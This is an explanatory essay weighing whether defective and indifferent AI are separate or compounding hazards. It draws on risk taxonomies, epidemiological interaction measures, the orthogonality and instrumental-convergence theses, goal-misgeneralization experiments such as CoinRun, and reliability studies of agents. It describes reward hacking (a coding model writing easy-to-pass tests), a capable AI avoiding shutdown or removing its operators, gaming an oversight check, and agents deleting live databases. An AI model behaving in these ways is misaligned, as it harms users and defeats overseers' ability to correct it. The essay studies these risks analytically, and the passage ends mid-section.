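# Defective and Amoral AI: Separate Risks or One Combined Hazard

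## What "defective" and "amoral" mean, and when two failures compound

A defective AI system can harm people by failing at its task, as when a medical chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose. An amoral system gives no weight to harming people, so it can harm them even when it succeeds at its task. Better data and more testing may fix a defective system, but they won't fix an amoral one that already does exactly what its makers asked.

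Many people intuitively think that the worst AI system would be both defective and amoral. This intuition contains two claims. The first is that a system with both failures does more harm than a system with only one. The second is that the two failures together do more harm than the sum of what each would add alone. The first claim can be true while the second is false, and most disputes over defective and amoral AI depend on which one someone is defending. Settling either claim requires defining "defective" and "amoral" more precisely than people do in ordinary speech.

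### Defect and indifference

A defect here means a failure of competence. The system has wrong beliefs, does its task badly, or behaves inconsistently from one run to the next. (In product-liability law, the word means a lack of the safety that people are entitled to expect.) *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), gives the example of an AI system that took a sarcastic remark for serious advice and suggested adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick. Nobody wanted that answer, and it served no purpose of the system or its makers.

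Competence depends on the task, so a system can be defective at one task and excellent at another. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of this year's international assessment of AI safety, notes that leading systems may do well at difficult tasks and still fail at simpler ones.

Indifference means that a system chooses actions with little or no regard for their effects on people, even when it could foresee those effects. A familiar example is the recommender system that picks the next video or post. *Position*, a conference paper on the competing meanings of "AI alignment", describes recommenders that maximise click rates, as their designers intended, and that critics accuse of feeding addiction and political polarisation (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026). An engineer who checked such a system against its specification would find no fault.

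A small formula makes the difference exact. Suppose that a system picks whichever action scores highest on

G − w × H

where G is how far the action serves the system's goal, H is the harm to people that the system predicts, and w is the weight on that harm. A defect spoils the estimates of G and H, or the execution of the action afterwards. Indifference is a w at or near zero. Nobody should expect to find a w written down inside a language model; the formula describes a pattern of behaviour, and it requires no view on whether the system has feelings.

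The formula also separates "amoral" from "immoral". An amoral system has a w of about zero, so it will harm people when harm lies on the way to its goal and leave them alone otherwise. An immoral system has a negative w, so harm counts in an action's favour. Most deliberate harm done with today's AI starts with a person, such as a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write scam messages. Shah and colleagues treat that as a separate risk, which they call misuse, whereas an amoral system can cause harm without anyone intending it.

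### Where the indifference sits

Indifference can sit in the model, in the objective that people gave it, or in the organisation that builds, buys or runs it. These occur separately in practice, as a scenario from Shah and colleagues shows for the first two. Developers train a system to write software and reward it according to how many of its proposed changes go into use. The system learns to get changes accepted rather than to write good code. It writes efficient code with mediocre tests that are easy to pass, and subtle faults surface only after release. The objective counted accepted changes and left out the people who would later depend on the software, and by the end of training the model's own behaviour takes no account of them either.

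The paper gives two routes to this result. In "specification gaming", the reward itself is wrong, as it is here. In "goal misgeneralization", the reward fits several goals equally well on the training data, and the model learns one that nobody intended. The second route can produce an indifferent model from an objective that looked decent, so reviewing the objective alone cannot rule out indifference.

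Deployer indifference is the same failure in an organisation, which gives too little weight to people's safety. Jha and colleagues include deploying unreliable or damaging systems with too little caution among the ways AI comes to do social harm. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a database that researchers at MIT and elsewhere compiled from existing lists of AI risks, has an entry for competition between developers, which raises the chance that they release "unsafe and error-prone systems". In such a case, a defect harms people because a company was indifferent to their safety. A hospital that skipped the trial period for a diagnostic tool to save money could expose patients to both failures combined, even if the tool itself was not amoral.

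### The four combinations

The two properties combine to give four kinds of system. The table illustrates each kind with the same invented product, software that schedules a care agency's home visits to elderly clients. "Caring" is shorthand for a system that gives real weight to harm to people.

| | Caring | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| **Competent** | Plans workable routes and keeps the visit to a frail client even when it is expensive | Finds the cheapest routes and drops remote clients, whatever happens to them |
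| **Defective** | Misreads some addresses, but holds staff in reserve for the frailest clients and raises an alarm after a missed visit | Drops remote clients, misreads the addresses of some it kept, and has neither reserve nor alarm |

Real systems fall somewhere along both scales, and the same software may account for one kind of harm and ignore another. A lender's model, for example, might give full weight to fraud against customers and none to the distress of a wrongly refused applicant. The table is still useful for checking what a classification of AI risk leaves out.

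### How existing classifications draw the line

Published classifications agree that unreliability and misdirected behaviour are different things. They disagree about where one stops and the other begins.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the coarsest treatment, placing both under a single heading, "Malfunctions". Its reliability entry covers fabricated information, flawed code and misleading advice. The other entry covers loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Loss of control is an outcome, though, and indifference is only one possible cause. The recommender system also does not obviously fit under the heading, because it does not malfunction.

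Slattery and colleagues collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorted them into seven domains with 24 subdomains. Their seventh domain, on safety, failures and limitations, lists the two failures separately. Entry 7.1 covers AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals or values. Entry 7.3 covers lack of capability or robustness, meaning systems that perform unreliably, especially in critical applications "or areas that require moral reasoning". A system that cannot work out who will get hurt therefore goes under 7.3, although it might behave exactly like one that works this out and proceeds anyway.

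The same database also classifies risks by cause, and one of its categories is intent. A risk counts as intentional if it arises from an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and as unintentional if the outcome was unexpected. The coders put 35% of risks in each group. This category matches the distinction between indifference and defect more closely than the subject headings do, because an indifferent system's harm is often predictable and a defective system's usually is not. However, it does not separate "amoral" from "immoral", because a recommender that predictably feeds addiction and a planned fraud are both intentional under its definition.

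Jha and colleagues divide harms by whether they come from a system's competence or its incompetence. "Harms from misdirected competence" come from systems that are highly competent at some set of tasks, and the main worry is a very capable system that pursues aims contrary to human interests. "Harms from incompetence" come from systems that are bad at some set of tasks. Jha and colleagues separate the two because fixing one may worsen the other. For example, reducing a language model's tendency to make things up lowers the harm from misinformation but also makes the model more capable. Someone who fears a capable system working against its overseers may not welcome that without specific countermeasures. The paper presents this as an argument and a question for experiment, and reports no measurements of the effect.

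The terms "defective" and "amoral" cover three of the four cells in the table above poorly or not at all. The competent, caring system needs no label. But an indifferent, incompetent system gets the same label as a well-meant one that makes mistakes, so the terms don't distinguish a combination of failures from a single failure.

Shah and colleagues make the most careful attempt at a boundary. They sort risks into four areas by what would reduce them: misuse, misalignment, mistakes, and structural risks (harms from the interplay of many people, organisations or systems, where changing any single one would not have helped). Misalignment is harm that the AI system "knowingly" causes against its developer's intent, while a mistake is harm that the system did not know it would cause.

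Whether a harmful output is a mistake or misaligned depends on what the AI system knows, and the paper tests this by looking for the reason behind the output. An *intrinsic* reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, and which must therefore be present in the system or its training process. The system need not be able to put the factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small auxiliary model that reads the network's internal activations, to detect it. An *extrinsic* reason lies in the outside world. In the paper's example, an AI system makes a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and nobody told the system. The harm depends on a fact that the system never had, so the output is a mistake. If the system had contained that fact and told the joke anyway, the reason would have been intrinsic and the output misaligned.

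Two people could apply this test to the same incident and expect to agree, but it does not separate defect from indifference. Intrinsic reasons include flawed beliefs as well as flawed goals, if they come from the model or its training. A model that learned something false from bad data can therefore count as misaligned, even though it failed for lack of competence. The pizza answer shows how little separates a mistake from misalignment. The paper lists it as a mistake, but if a probe could find a trace of "this is sarcasm" in the model's activations, the same answer would seem to count as misalignment.

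Biased models are the clearest example of disagreement between classifications. Shah and colleagues use lending systems that disproportionately reject minority applicants as their first scenario of *misalignment*, because some part of the model changes its assessment depending on the applicant's protected status. Jha and colleagues classify policing software that has learned shallow or biased associations from its training data as a harm from *incompetence*. The two cases have much the same structure, so anyone who counts incidents of each type will get totals that depend on whose labels they use.

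The classifications establish that the two failures are worth telling apart, but the literature mostly leaves open what happens when a system has both. Shah and colleagues say that their risk areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, that many real scenarios will mix them, and that future work should look for remedies specific to these mixtures. Their worked example is a misaligned system that recruits a malicious human, which combines misalignment with misuse but does not include mistakes. Slattery and colleagues state that their database could not capture interactions between risks.

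### When two failures compound

Epidemiologists have a standard method for this, because they often need to know whether two hazards are worse together than separately. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, begin from the obvious comparison: take the effect of both factors together, and subtract the effect of each one alone. With harm as the outcome and the two AI failures as the factors, the measure simplifies to

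harm(both) − harm(defect only) − harm(indifference only) + harm(neither)

VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Attributing Effects to Interactions*, call the equivalent expression for risks the standard interaction contrast on the additive scale. If it is positive, the failures compound. If it is zero, each failure adds only its own harm. If it is negative, the failures partly overlap, so the second adds less harm than it would have alone.

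In an invented example, a competent, caring system does 1 unit of harm, since even good systems do some. A defect alone raises the harm to 4, indifference alone raises it to 24, and both together raise it to 36. The defect adds 3 to the baseline and indifference adds 23, so if their effects simply added up, a system with both would do 1 + 3 + 23 = 27 units of harm. It does 36, so compounding accounts for the other 9 units, a quarter of the total.

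In ratio terms, the defect multiplies the baseline harm by 4 and indifference multiplies it by 24. If the two effects multiplied each other, the system with both would do 4 × 24 = 96 units of harm, but it does only 36. The multiplicative measure divides the actual figure by the predicted one, which gives 36 / 96 = 0.375. A value below 1 means the joint effect is smaller than the product, so the failures do not compound on this scale.

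Both results are correct, and the pattern also appears in real data. VanderWeele and Knol find it in data from 1986 on lung cancer among people exposed to asbestos, smoking, or both. Their tutorial also contains constructed examples in which one of the two measures shows no interaction.

| Case | Neither | First factor only | Second factor only | Both | Additive contrast | Multiplicative ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
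| Invented AI harms (defect, indifference) | 1 | 4 | 24 | 36 | +9 | 0.375 |
| Lung cancer risk (asbestos, smoking) | 0.0011 | 0.0067 | 0.0095 | 0.0450 | +0.0299 | 0.78 |
| Constructed, no additive interaction | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Constructed, no multiplicative interaction | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.10 | +0.03 | 1 |

The last two rows illustrate a general result. Whenever both factors affect the outcome, they must interact on at least one of the scales. Saying that defect and indifference "interact" therefore adds almost nothing to saying that each of them matters. The claim that they "multiply" each other's harm is much more definite, and it is false in the example above.

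Which scale to use depends on the purpose. VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both, but they consider the additive one more relevant to public health because it shows where a limited effort would prevent the most harm. In the cancer data, removing the asbestos would prevent about 355 cancers among 10,000 exposed smokers and 56 among 10,000 exposed non-smokers, so the smokers' homes should come first. Judging by the ratios alone would put non-smokers first, because asbestos multiplies their risk by about 6 and a smoker's by only about 4.7.

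The same reasoning applies to the invented AI systems. Repairing the defect in the caring system lowers its harm from 4 units to 1, a reduction of 3. Repairing the same defect in the indifferent system lowers its harm from 36 to 24, a reduction of 12. The second repair prevents four times as much harm, even though it is the smaller reduction in percentage terms. From here on, "compounding" therefore means an additive contrast above zero.

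A measured contrast would also be hard to interpret, because systems with both failures may differ from other systems in further ways. VanderWeele and Knol give the example of a housing programme for homeless adults. If the programme worked better for those with part-time jobs, that would not show that finding people jobs would make it work better, since employment might merely be a sign of better mental health. With AI, the deployer is the likely source of such differences. A careless company may skip testing, choose a crude objective, and also give the system more authority, more access and more decisions to make. Its product would then do far more harm than others, but part of the excess would come from this greater exposure rather than from an interaction between defect and indifference.

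The contrast also shows how different the two claims at the start are. If the first three harms stay at 1, 4 and 24 and the last is 36, the system with both failures is the worst of the four and the failures compound. If the last is 26, that system is still the worst, but the contrast is −1, so the failures do not compound. If the last is 15, that system is no longer the worst, because a defect makes the caring system more harmful but the indifferent one less harmful, as would happen if incompetence limited the damage it could do. VanderWeele and Knol call this reversal a qualitative or crossover interaction, and it appears whether one compares harms by difference or by ratio. Anyone who thinks an indifferent system is dangerous mainly because it is competent is predicting something close to this last case.

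## The view that competence is what makes an indifferent system dangerous

In a Reddit question-and-answer session in October 2015, a teacher asked the physicist Stephen Hawking what she should tell students who were interested in AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, he answered that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". He compared a superintelligent AI to someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill despite having nothing against ants. Hawking had thought about the wording, and UPI (2015) reported that he spent weeks on his replies.

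In the formula G − w × H, the person in charge of the dam gives harm to ants a weight of zero, and the ants drown because the dam works. Someone equally indifferent who could not get a dam built would not have flooded the anthill. On this view, a defect limits the damage that an indifferent AI system can do. To defend this view, its supporters have to show that competence does not also produce concern for people, and that competence increases the harm an indifferent system does.

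### Intelligence without concern for people

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis, after the two axes of a graph, where a position on one does not fix the position on the other. A brilliant system could have the sole aim of counting the grains of sand on an island or calculating digits of pi forever. The thesis opposes the common expectation that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see that harming people is wrong.

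The thesis depends on what Bostrom means by intelligence, which is roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. The same planning software can find the fastest route for an ambulance or a getaway car.

Even if a very intelligent system arrived at true moral beliefs, they might not change what it does. Bostrom cites David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Even if Hume was wrong, a system might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or might become extremely intelligent without acquiring such beliefs at all. Bostrom also borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and who could still plan flawlessly even if he is irrational.

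Bostrom allows some exceptions. For instance, a very unintelligent system may not have enough memory to hold complex motivations. Concern for people is presumably complex, so a system may need some competence before it can care about them. But high competence does not rule out a simple, indifferent goal.

The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom says in a footnote that it does not cover how easy it would be to give a system any particular goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people go from claiming that hostile AI is possible to claiming that it is likely. The post is right that these are different claims. The possibility alone shows that nobody can count on intelligence to remove indifference, but only evidence about how systems are trained could show how often competence and indifference occur together.

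Bostrom supports the second step with a separate argument, the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. A system whose goal is to calculate pi will calculate more digits if it stays switched on, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. The more intelligent a system is, the more likely it is to notice such reasons. A pi-calculator with little intelligence would ignore the off switch, but a very capable one might work out that its operators are an obstacle. If it is also indifferent to them, the harm to them would not count against removing them.

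### Failing with the skills intact

Robustness is how well a system keeps working in situations unlike its training. Engineers often treat it as a single quantity, but Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, proposes two, because a system's capabilities and its aims can each survive or fail in a new setting. A system whose capabilities fail breaks, while one that keeps its capabilities but not its aims will competently pursue something other than what its designers wanted. Mikulik considers the second failure generally more dangerous, since a capable enough system might hinder attempts to shut it down. He matches the two outcomes to what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls benign and malign failures.

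Making a system more robust is therefore not always an improvement. Mikulik suggests that if a system's aims will go wrong in a new setting, people may prefer it to "get totally confused". On this view, a defect can protect people from an indifferent system.

Mikulik admits he has no obvious way to measure the two quantities. A reader commenting on *2-D Robustness* suggests inferring the system's apparent goal from its behaviour, then counting how many training steps a fresh system needs to do equally well at that goal. According to another comment, the distinction matters because failures of capability may disappear as systems grow, while failures of aim may get worse.

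Two years later, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced a small-scale version of the outcome Mikulik feared. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for what it does. One of their games was CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else was rewarded. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

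The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran skilfully to the right-hand end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. Its skills had carried over to the new levels, but it had apparently learned the goal of moving right, which in training had always led to the coin.

The agent might instead have learned to head for the wall, so the researchers made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through it every time. They found similar failures in three other games.

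| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
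| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Went out of its way to collect surplus keys before opening the last chests |

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal way to tell this failure from plain incompetence. They compare how probable an agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing a goal with how probable it would be if the agent were following a fixed routine with no goal. In a small grid world, an agent that reliably walked to where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. An agent that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting point moved had a probability of 0.07. The method is hard to use in large environments because the calculation quickly becomes intractable.

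Other researchers reproduced the CoinRun result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). They also found that an agent learned to find coins anywhere in a level if the coins appeared at random within the rightmost 20% of it during training. Langosco and colleagues saw a large improvement when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent learned to seek the coin after further training on the changed levels, without receiving any reward information there. The original agent was already good at running and dodging, so these changes had to correct only its goal.

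The experiments are good evidence that an agent can be competent and still pursue the wrong goal. They also suggest that this kind of failure requires competence. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent whose training is not varied enough to teach robust skills tends to memorise a sequence of moves, which then fails in a new setting. Such an agent is too defective to pursue the wrong goal effectively.

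These experiments are much weaker evidence that the competent failure does more harm. In CoinRun, an agent that runs past the coin gets no reward, the same as one that falls into a pit, and the game has no people for the agent to disregard. Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incapable one can only cause accidents. This is plausible where an agent can do more damage than it can in a video game, but it is a prediction that still has to be tested with experiments on capability and harm.

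### Well-meaning systems that blunder

Alignment researchers define "intent alignment" by a system's aims rather than its competence. A system is aligned with its operator in this sense if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, when she prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned because it was trying to please her. Teaching it her tastes would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

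A system that is trying to help can make serious mistakes. It might misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or build another AI system that is not aligned. People who favour the definition still tend to see motivation as the more urgent problem, because a system that is trying to help has a reason to ask questions and avoid irreversible steps while it is unsure. An indifferent system has no such reason unless caution happens to serve its goal.

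Critics of this ranking doubt that good intentions offer so much protection. A well-meaning system could give people new powers faster than their judgement can adapt, or persuade them with moral arguments that are convincing but wrong. If it is good at acting but not at understanding what people need, it could also carry out a mistaken plan extremely well, so competence can make a caring system more dangerous too. This criticism refutes the claim that competence is dangerous only in an indifferent system, but not the weaker claim that competence makes an indifferent system dangerous.

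### Why a later failure may do more damage

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne go further and argue that preventing failures can be harmful. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent her fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so a fall that would have broken a few bones could kill her.

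Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur at some point.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have reached at its first failure.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

Together, these premises imply that we should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and challenge anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to say which premise is false.

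The argument is about safety measures in general, but it also applies to repairing a defect in an indifferent system. Suppose a trading agent ignores the losses it causes to other people and crashes every few days. The crashes limit its power, because its owner trusts it with only a small account while they continue. Once engineers fix them, the owner gives the agent more money and more markets to trade in, and its indifference affects many more people.

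The third premise does not hold for all technology. Cappelen and colleagues exempt sterilised surgical instruments and labels on hospital medicines, for example, because these precautions do not help the instruments or medicines become more dangerous. The argument therefore has little force against fixing an AI system whose role will stay the same, such as a scheduling tool that an agency has no plans to expand. Their definition of failure also requires at least 10,000 deaths. They say other definitions would work too, but that the choice is delicate. A crash that harms nobody is far less serious than the failures they have in mind.

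An optimist might reject the first premise and hope that safety improves faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety depends on fallible people and institutions. They add that safety gets disproportionately harder to improve as it nears perfection, much as hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye, while causing damage doesn't require such precision. Even if safety and danger grew at the same pace, a temporary lapse would do more harm the later it came.

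Others might reject the second premise, because people can soften a fall even when they cannot prevent it. Cappelen and colleagues think that softening the worst failures will be very difficult, but they accept that some measures can help both to prevent a fall and to soften it. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber go higher and also give her something to grab as she falls. A shutdown mechanism that still works on a powerful system might do the same for AI.

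The weakest part of the argument is its focus on the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues themselves describe a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. We can save only the village. Saving it raises the toll of the first attack from 2,000 to 30,000, but lowers the total from 432,000 to 430,000, so we should obviously save it. They answer that AI is unlike this example, because later disasters are not certain and an early one might help prevent them. Safer AI might also attract more funding and bring a final disaster forward.

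These answers are reasonable, but they depend on how people respond to an early failure. A low fall protects the climber only if she then stops climbing. The owner of the trading agent will probably repair it and keep using it, in which case the defect only delays the larger harm. Cappelen and colleagues say that if their reasoning is right about one climb, it applies to all of them. That would help only if people refused the chalk each time, and companies rarely decline to repair a product they want to sell.

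### Could a system that misreads its makers become powerful?

A different objection is that the competent, indifferent system is incoherent. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) discusses a scenario in which programmers tell an AI to maximise human pleasure and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore finds it odd to call such a machine superintelligent when we would question the sanity of a person who proposed the same plan.

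Loosemore discusses an earlier exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that learned to value smiling faces from photographs and then filled the galaxy with tiny molecular smileys. Hibbard replied that this AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face.

Loosemore himself adds that any very intelligent system would know its reasoning can go wrong, since its information is incomplete and its designers make errors. Its programmers could tell it that the dopamine plan is the result of such an error. The scenario works only if the system answers that it doesn't care, which Loosemore says would require it to treat its conclusions as infallible while knowing that they are not. He expects that such a system would modify itself to remove this contradiction from its design. In a longer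 version he posted on the forum LessWrong, he also asks how such a system could have become superintelligent, since it would probably have ignored inconvenient facts throughout its development.

The usual reply is that the system may understand perfectly well that its programmers meant something else, and correctly predict that people will hate the drip, without having any goal that this information would affect. In the formula, its estimate of H is accurate and w is zero. It has not drawn a false conclusion, so it has no contradiction to remove. In the passages that Loosemore quotes, Yudkowsky makes the related point that people imagine an AI reading its own code and kindly reinterpreting it, but the machine contains no separate reader with better motives than the code provides.

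Loosemore answers that programmers could add code that checks each plan against what they intended. Yudkowsky thinks this is an extremely good idea, but worries that the AI might satisfy the check by rewiring the programmers' brains. Loosemore objects that the AI would do so only if its designers had ranked efficiency above asking permission, and that they could easily rank efficiency lower. If he is right, people can make a system caring by building it to give weight to what they want, but that does not show that an indifferent system is impossible.

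His objection succeeds against one version of the story, in which a brilliant nanny sincerely wants to do what its makers meant, yet never notices their protests. His point about development even supports the view that competence is the danger. If a system that reasons badly everywhere could never become powerful, then severe defects limit what an indifferent system can do, and the powerful systems to worry about are those that reason well.

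### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that an indifferent system could be good at reaching its goals, but they doubt that this is the same kind of intelligence that would let a system escape human control. In their reconstruction, the standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity combines the orthogonality thesis with the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of our control. That premise seems to be about *general* intelligence, like a human's but greater, while the orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion does not follow.

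Müller and Cannon argue that orthogonality is doubtful if both premises use the general sense of intelligence. People can reflect on their goals, sometimes revise them on ethical grounds, and act on the result. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could realize that this was a waste of a life. A system that greatly exceeded human abilities should be able to do the same.

If both premises use the instrumental sense, the loss of control is doubtful. Programs such as AlphaZero already play chess and Go far better than any human without posing a threat to anyone. A chess program has no information about anything outside the board, and Müller and Cannon ask how it could come to act beyond the game. To operate in the wider world, it would seem to need an understanding of people, including how they reflect on their goals.

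Bostrom's paper partly answers each half of this dilemma. A system considering a new final goal will normally judge the change by its current goal, and by that standard the change usually looks like a loss. People often revise a goal because it conflicts with something else they value, but a system that values only paperclips has no other value to conflict with its goal. Bostrom lists exceptions, such as an agent that might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that others will trust it. Competence could therefore sometimes lead a system to take on something close to concern for people, though nothing guarantees it. Human beings sometimes revise their goals, which shows that general intelligence permits this, but orthogonality requires only that some intelligent systems would not.

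Someone can understand ethics without being moved by it. A successful fraudster, for example, often understands very well what his victims value. A system could in principle have broad knowledge of human morality and use it only to predict what people will do. Müller and Cannon grant that an instrumental superintelligence is possible, although they have significant doubts about it. They are right that success at board games is poor evidence that such a system is coming.

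The dispute matters a great deal for the risk of human extinction but much less for ordinary harm. Müller and Cannon conclude that instrumental AI could still cause very significant damage if people design or use it badly. A recommender can feed addiction just by being good at predicting what people will click on, without reflecting on its goals or escaping anyone's control. If its predictions were worse, it would probably keep fewer people addicted.

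## The view that most harm comes from systems that do not work

Many AI systems that have hurt people worked badly. Michigan's MIDAS software, for instance, falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud, and one of the people accused had to file for bankruptcy. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue from cases like this that the first thing to ask about an AI system is whether it works. They think companies, journalists, policymakers and even critics of AI usually skip this question, a habit they call the functionality assumption.

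### The case against starting with values

In the formula G − w × H, making a system more caring means raising w, the weight on predicted harm. But if its predictions of harm are no better than a coin toss, raising w only makes the system avoid falsely predicted harms, and it still misses real ones. Reducing the harm it does requires improving its predictions or switching it off.

Raji and colleagues find a similar problem in attempts to make AI fair. Auditors of hiring software mostly check the four-fifths rule, under which a protected group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. They rarely mention whether the software can tell good candidates from bad ones. A program that picked applicants at random would usually pass. Likewise, explaining a rejection to an applicant helps her do better next time only if the program's reasons relate to the job.

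Asking first whether a product works also makes it easier to act, because a product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its harms. With a working product, people have to weigh both and may disagree about them. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a misleading claim about a product without showing that anyone meant to deceive, and buyers can sue under warranty law if goods are unfit for their ordinary purpose. Neither the agency nor the buyer has to prove anything about a machine's values. The law has gaps, though. When Raji and colleagues wrote, defective software had never led to a product-liability verdict.

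Proponents of this view also object that warnings about powerful AI can double as advertising. Lee Vinsel calls this "criti-hype", criticism that repeats sellers' boasts to raise alarm. Cambridge Analytica, the firm accused of swaying voters with personality profiles, turned out to be "barely better than chance" at assigning those profiles. In 2022, Raji and colleagues called the fear of losing control of a highly intelligent AI "extremely premature" because it assumes the industry can get AI to carry out any clearly stated objective.

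### Four kinds of failure

To show how often the assumption fails, Raji and colleagues began with a public spreadsheet of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a product said to use AI or data had reportedly caused harm because its technology failed. They sorted the causes into four classes and illustrated them with well-known cases.

| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
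|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | No system could do the job, because the data have no real link to what it is supposed to predict, or the right data do not exist | In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced software to infer criminality from faces |
| Engineering failures | The makers design or build the system badly, or leave out safeguards | Idaho's formula for disability support relied on corrupt data, after its makers had thrown out two-thirds of the records |
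| Failures after deployment | The system meets conditions, attacks or uses that its makers did not plan for | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photos in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches |
| Communication failures | Sellers make false or exaggerated claims | ScaleFactor sold AI bookkeeping, but dozens of accountants did most of it by hand |

Systems given impossible tasks are the best examples for this view. Neither different values nor better engineering would enable a program to detect criminals from their faces.

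The collection shows that AI products fail in many ways, but it can't show that failure causes most of the harm. Raji and colleagues selected cases in which the technology had failed, so they would have left out harm from a system that worked as designed, such as a recommender. Their cases also end in 2021, before today's chatbots and agents.

Some of the engineering failures that Raji and colleagues describe also look like indifference. After a cheating scandal in English exams for international students in the UK, a testing company used voice recognition to look for impostors and classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid. The Home Office started cancelling visas although it lacked the expertise to check the results. Raji and colleagues count this as a design failure because the system was designed far more to find cheats than to protect people who had not cheated. In the formula, that is a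 low w rather than a bad estimate of H. So their category of systems that don't work includes some that give people too little weight.

### Capable agents that are still unreliable

Most of Raji and colleagues' examples are products that never did what their sellers promised. Today's AI agents can do a great deal, so anyone who still considers defects the main hazard needs a different argument. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, provide much of that argument in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and describe it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They don't think AI is useless, and in their newsletter of the same name they reject the label of AI sceptics. Their main claim is that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, rather than when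 companies develop it.

Narayanan gave his latest statement of the view in a conference talk, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) in AI as Normal Technology. He said that an agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, in which case a company could use it only for those tasks. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, which would make it nearly useless for unattended work. None of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between the two.

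The team therefore measured reliability separately from accuracy, in four parts:

- **Consistency:** whether the agent succeeds at the same tasks each time
- **Robustness:** whether it copes with small changes in its environment
- **Calibration:** whether it can tell, looking back, if it did the task correctly
- **Operational safety:** whether people can recover from its failures, or whether it does something like deleting a company's live database

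They tested models that three leading companies had released over roughly two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan concludes that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working in high-stakes settings, and working without human supervision. He says companies that rushed to automate with agents are discovering the costs and sometimes the legal liabilities.

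These results are good evidence that capable agents can still be defective. How much the gain in reliability matters depends on the starting scores, since ten points would matter much more for an agent at 85% than for one at 40%. Reliability also does not guarantee concern for people, since a system can consistently pursue the wrong goal, as the CoinRun agent did.

Narayanan argues that people should focus on how much authority AI systems get rather than on their values. People who worry about AI systems owning and running companies usually ask whether those systems would be aligned, but he argues that such a future would be dystopian either way, because of what it would do to human dignity and democratic government. He thinks people should refuse to hand over that much control instead of hoping that alignment will make it safe. He and Kapoor also argue in AI as Normal Technology that people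 can control AI without aligning it, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard.

### How people might hand power to mediocre AI

A piece of speculative fiction imagines how unreliable systems could gain a lot of power, though this may seem unlikely. Its writer doubts most stories about superintelligent machines taking over.

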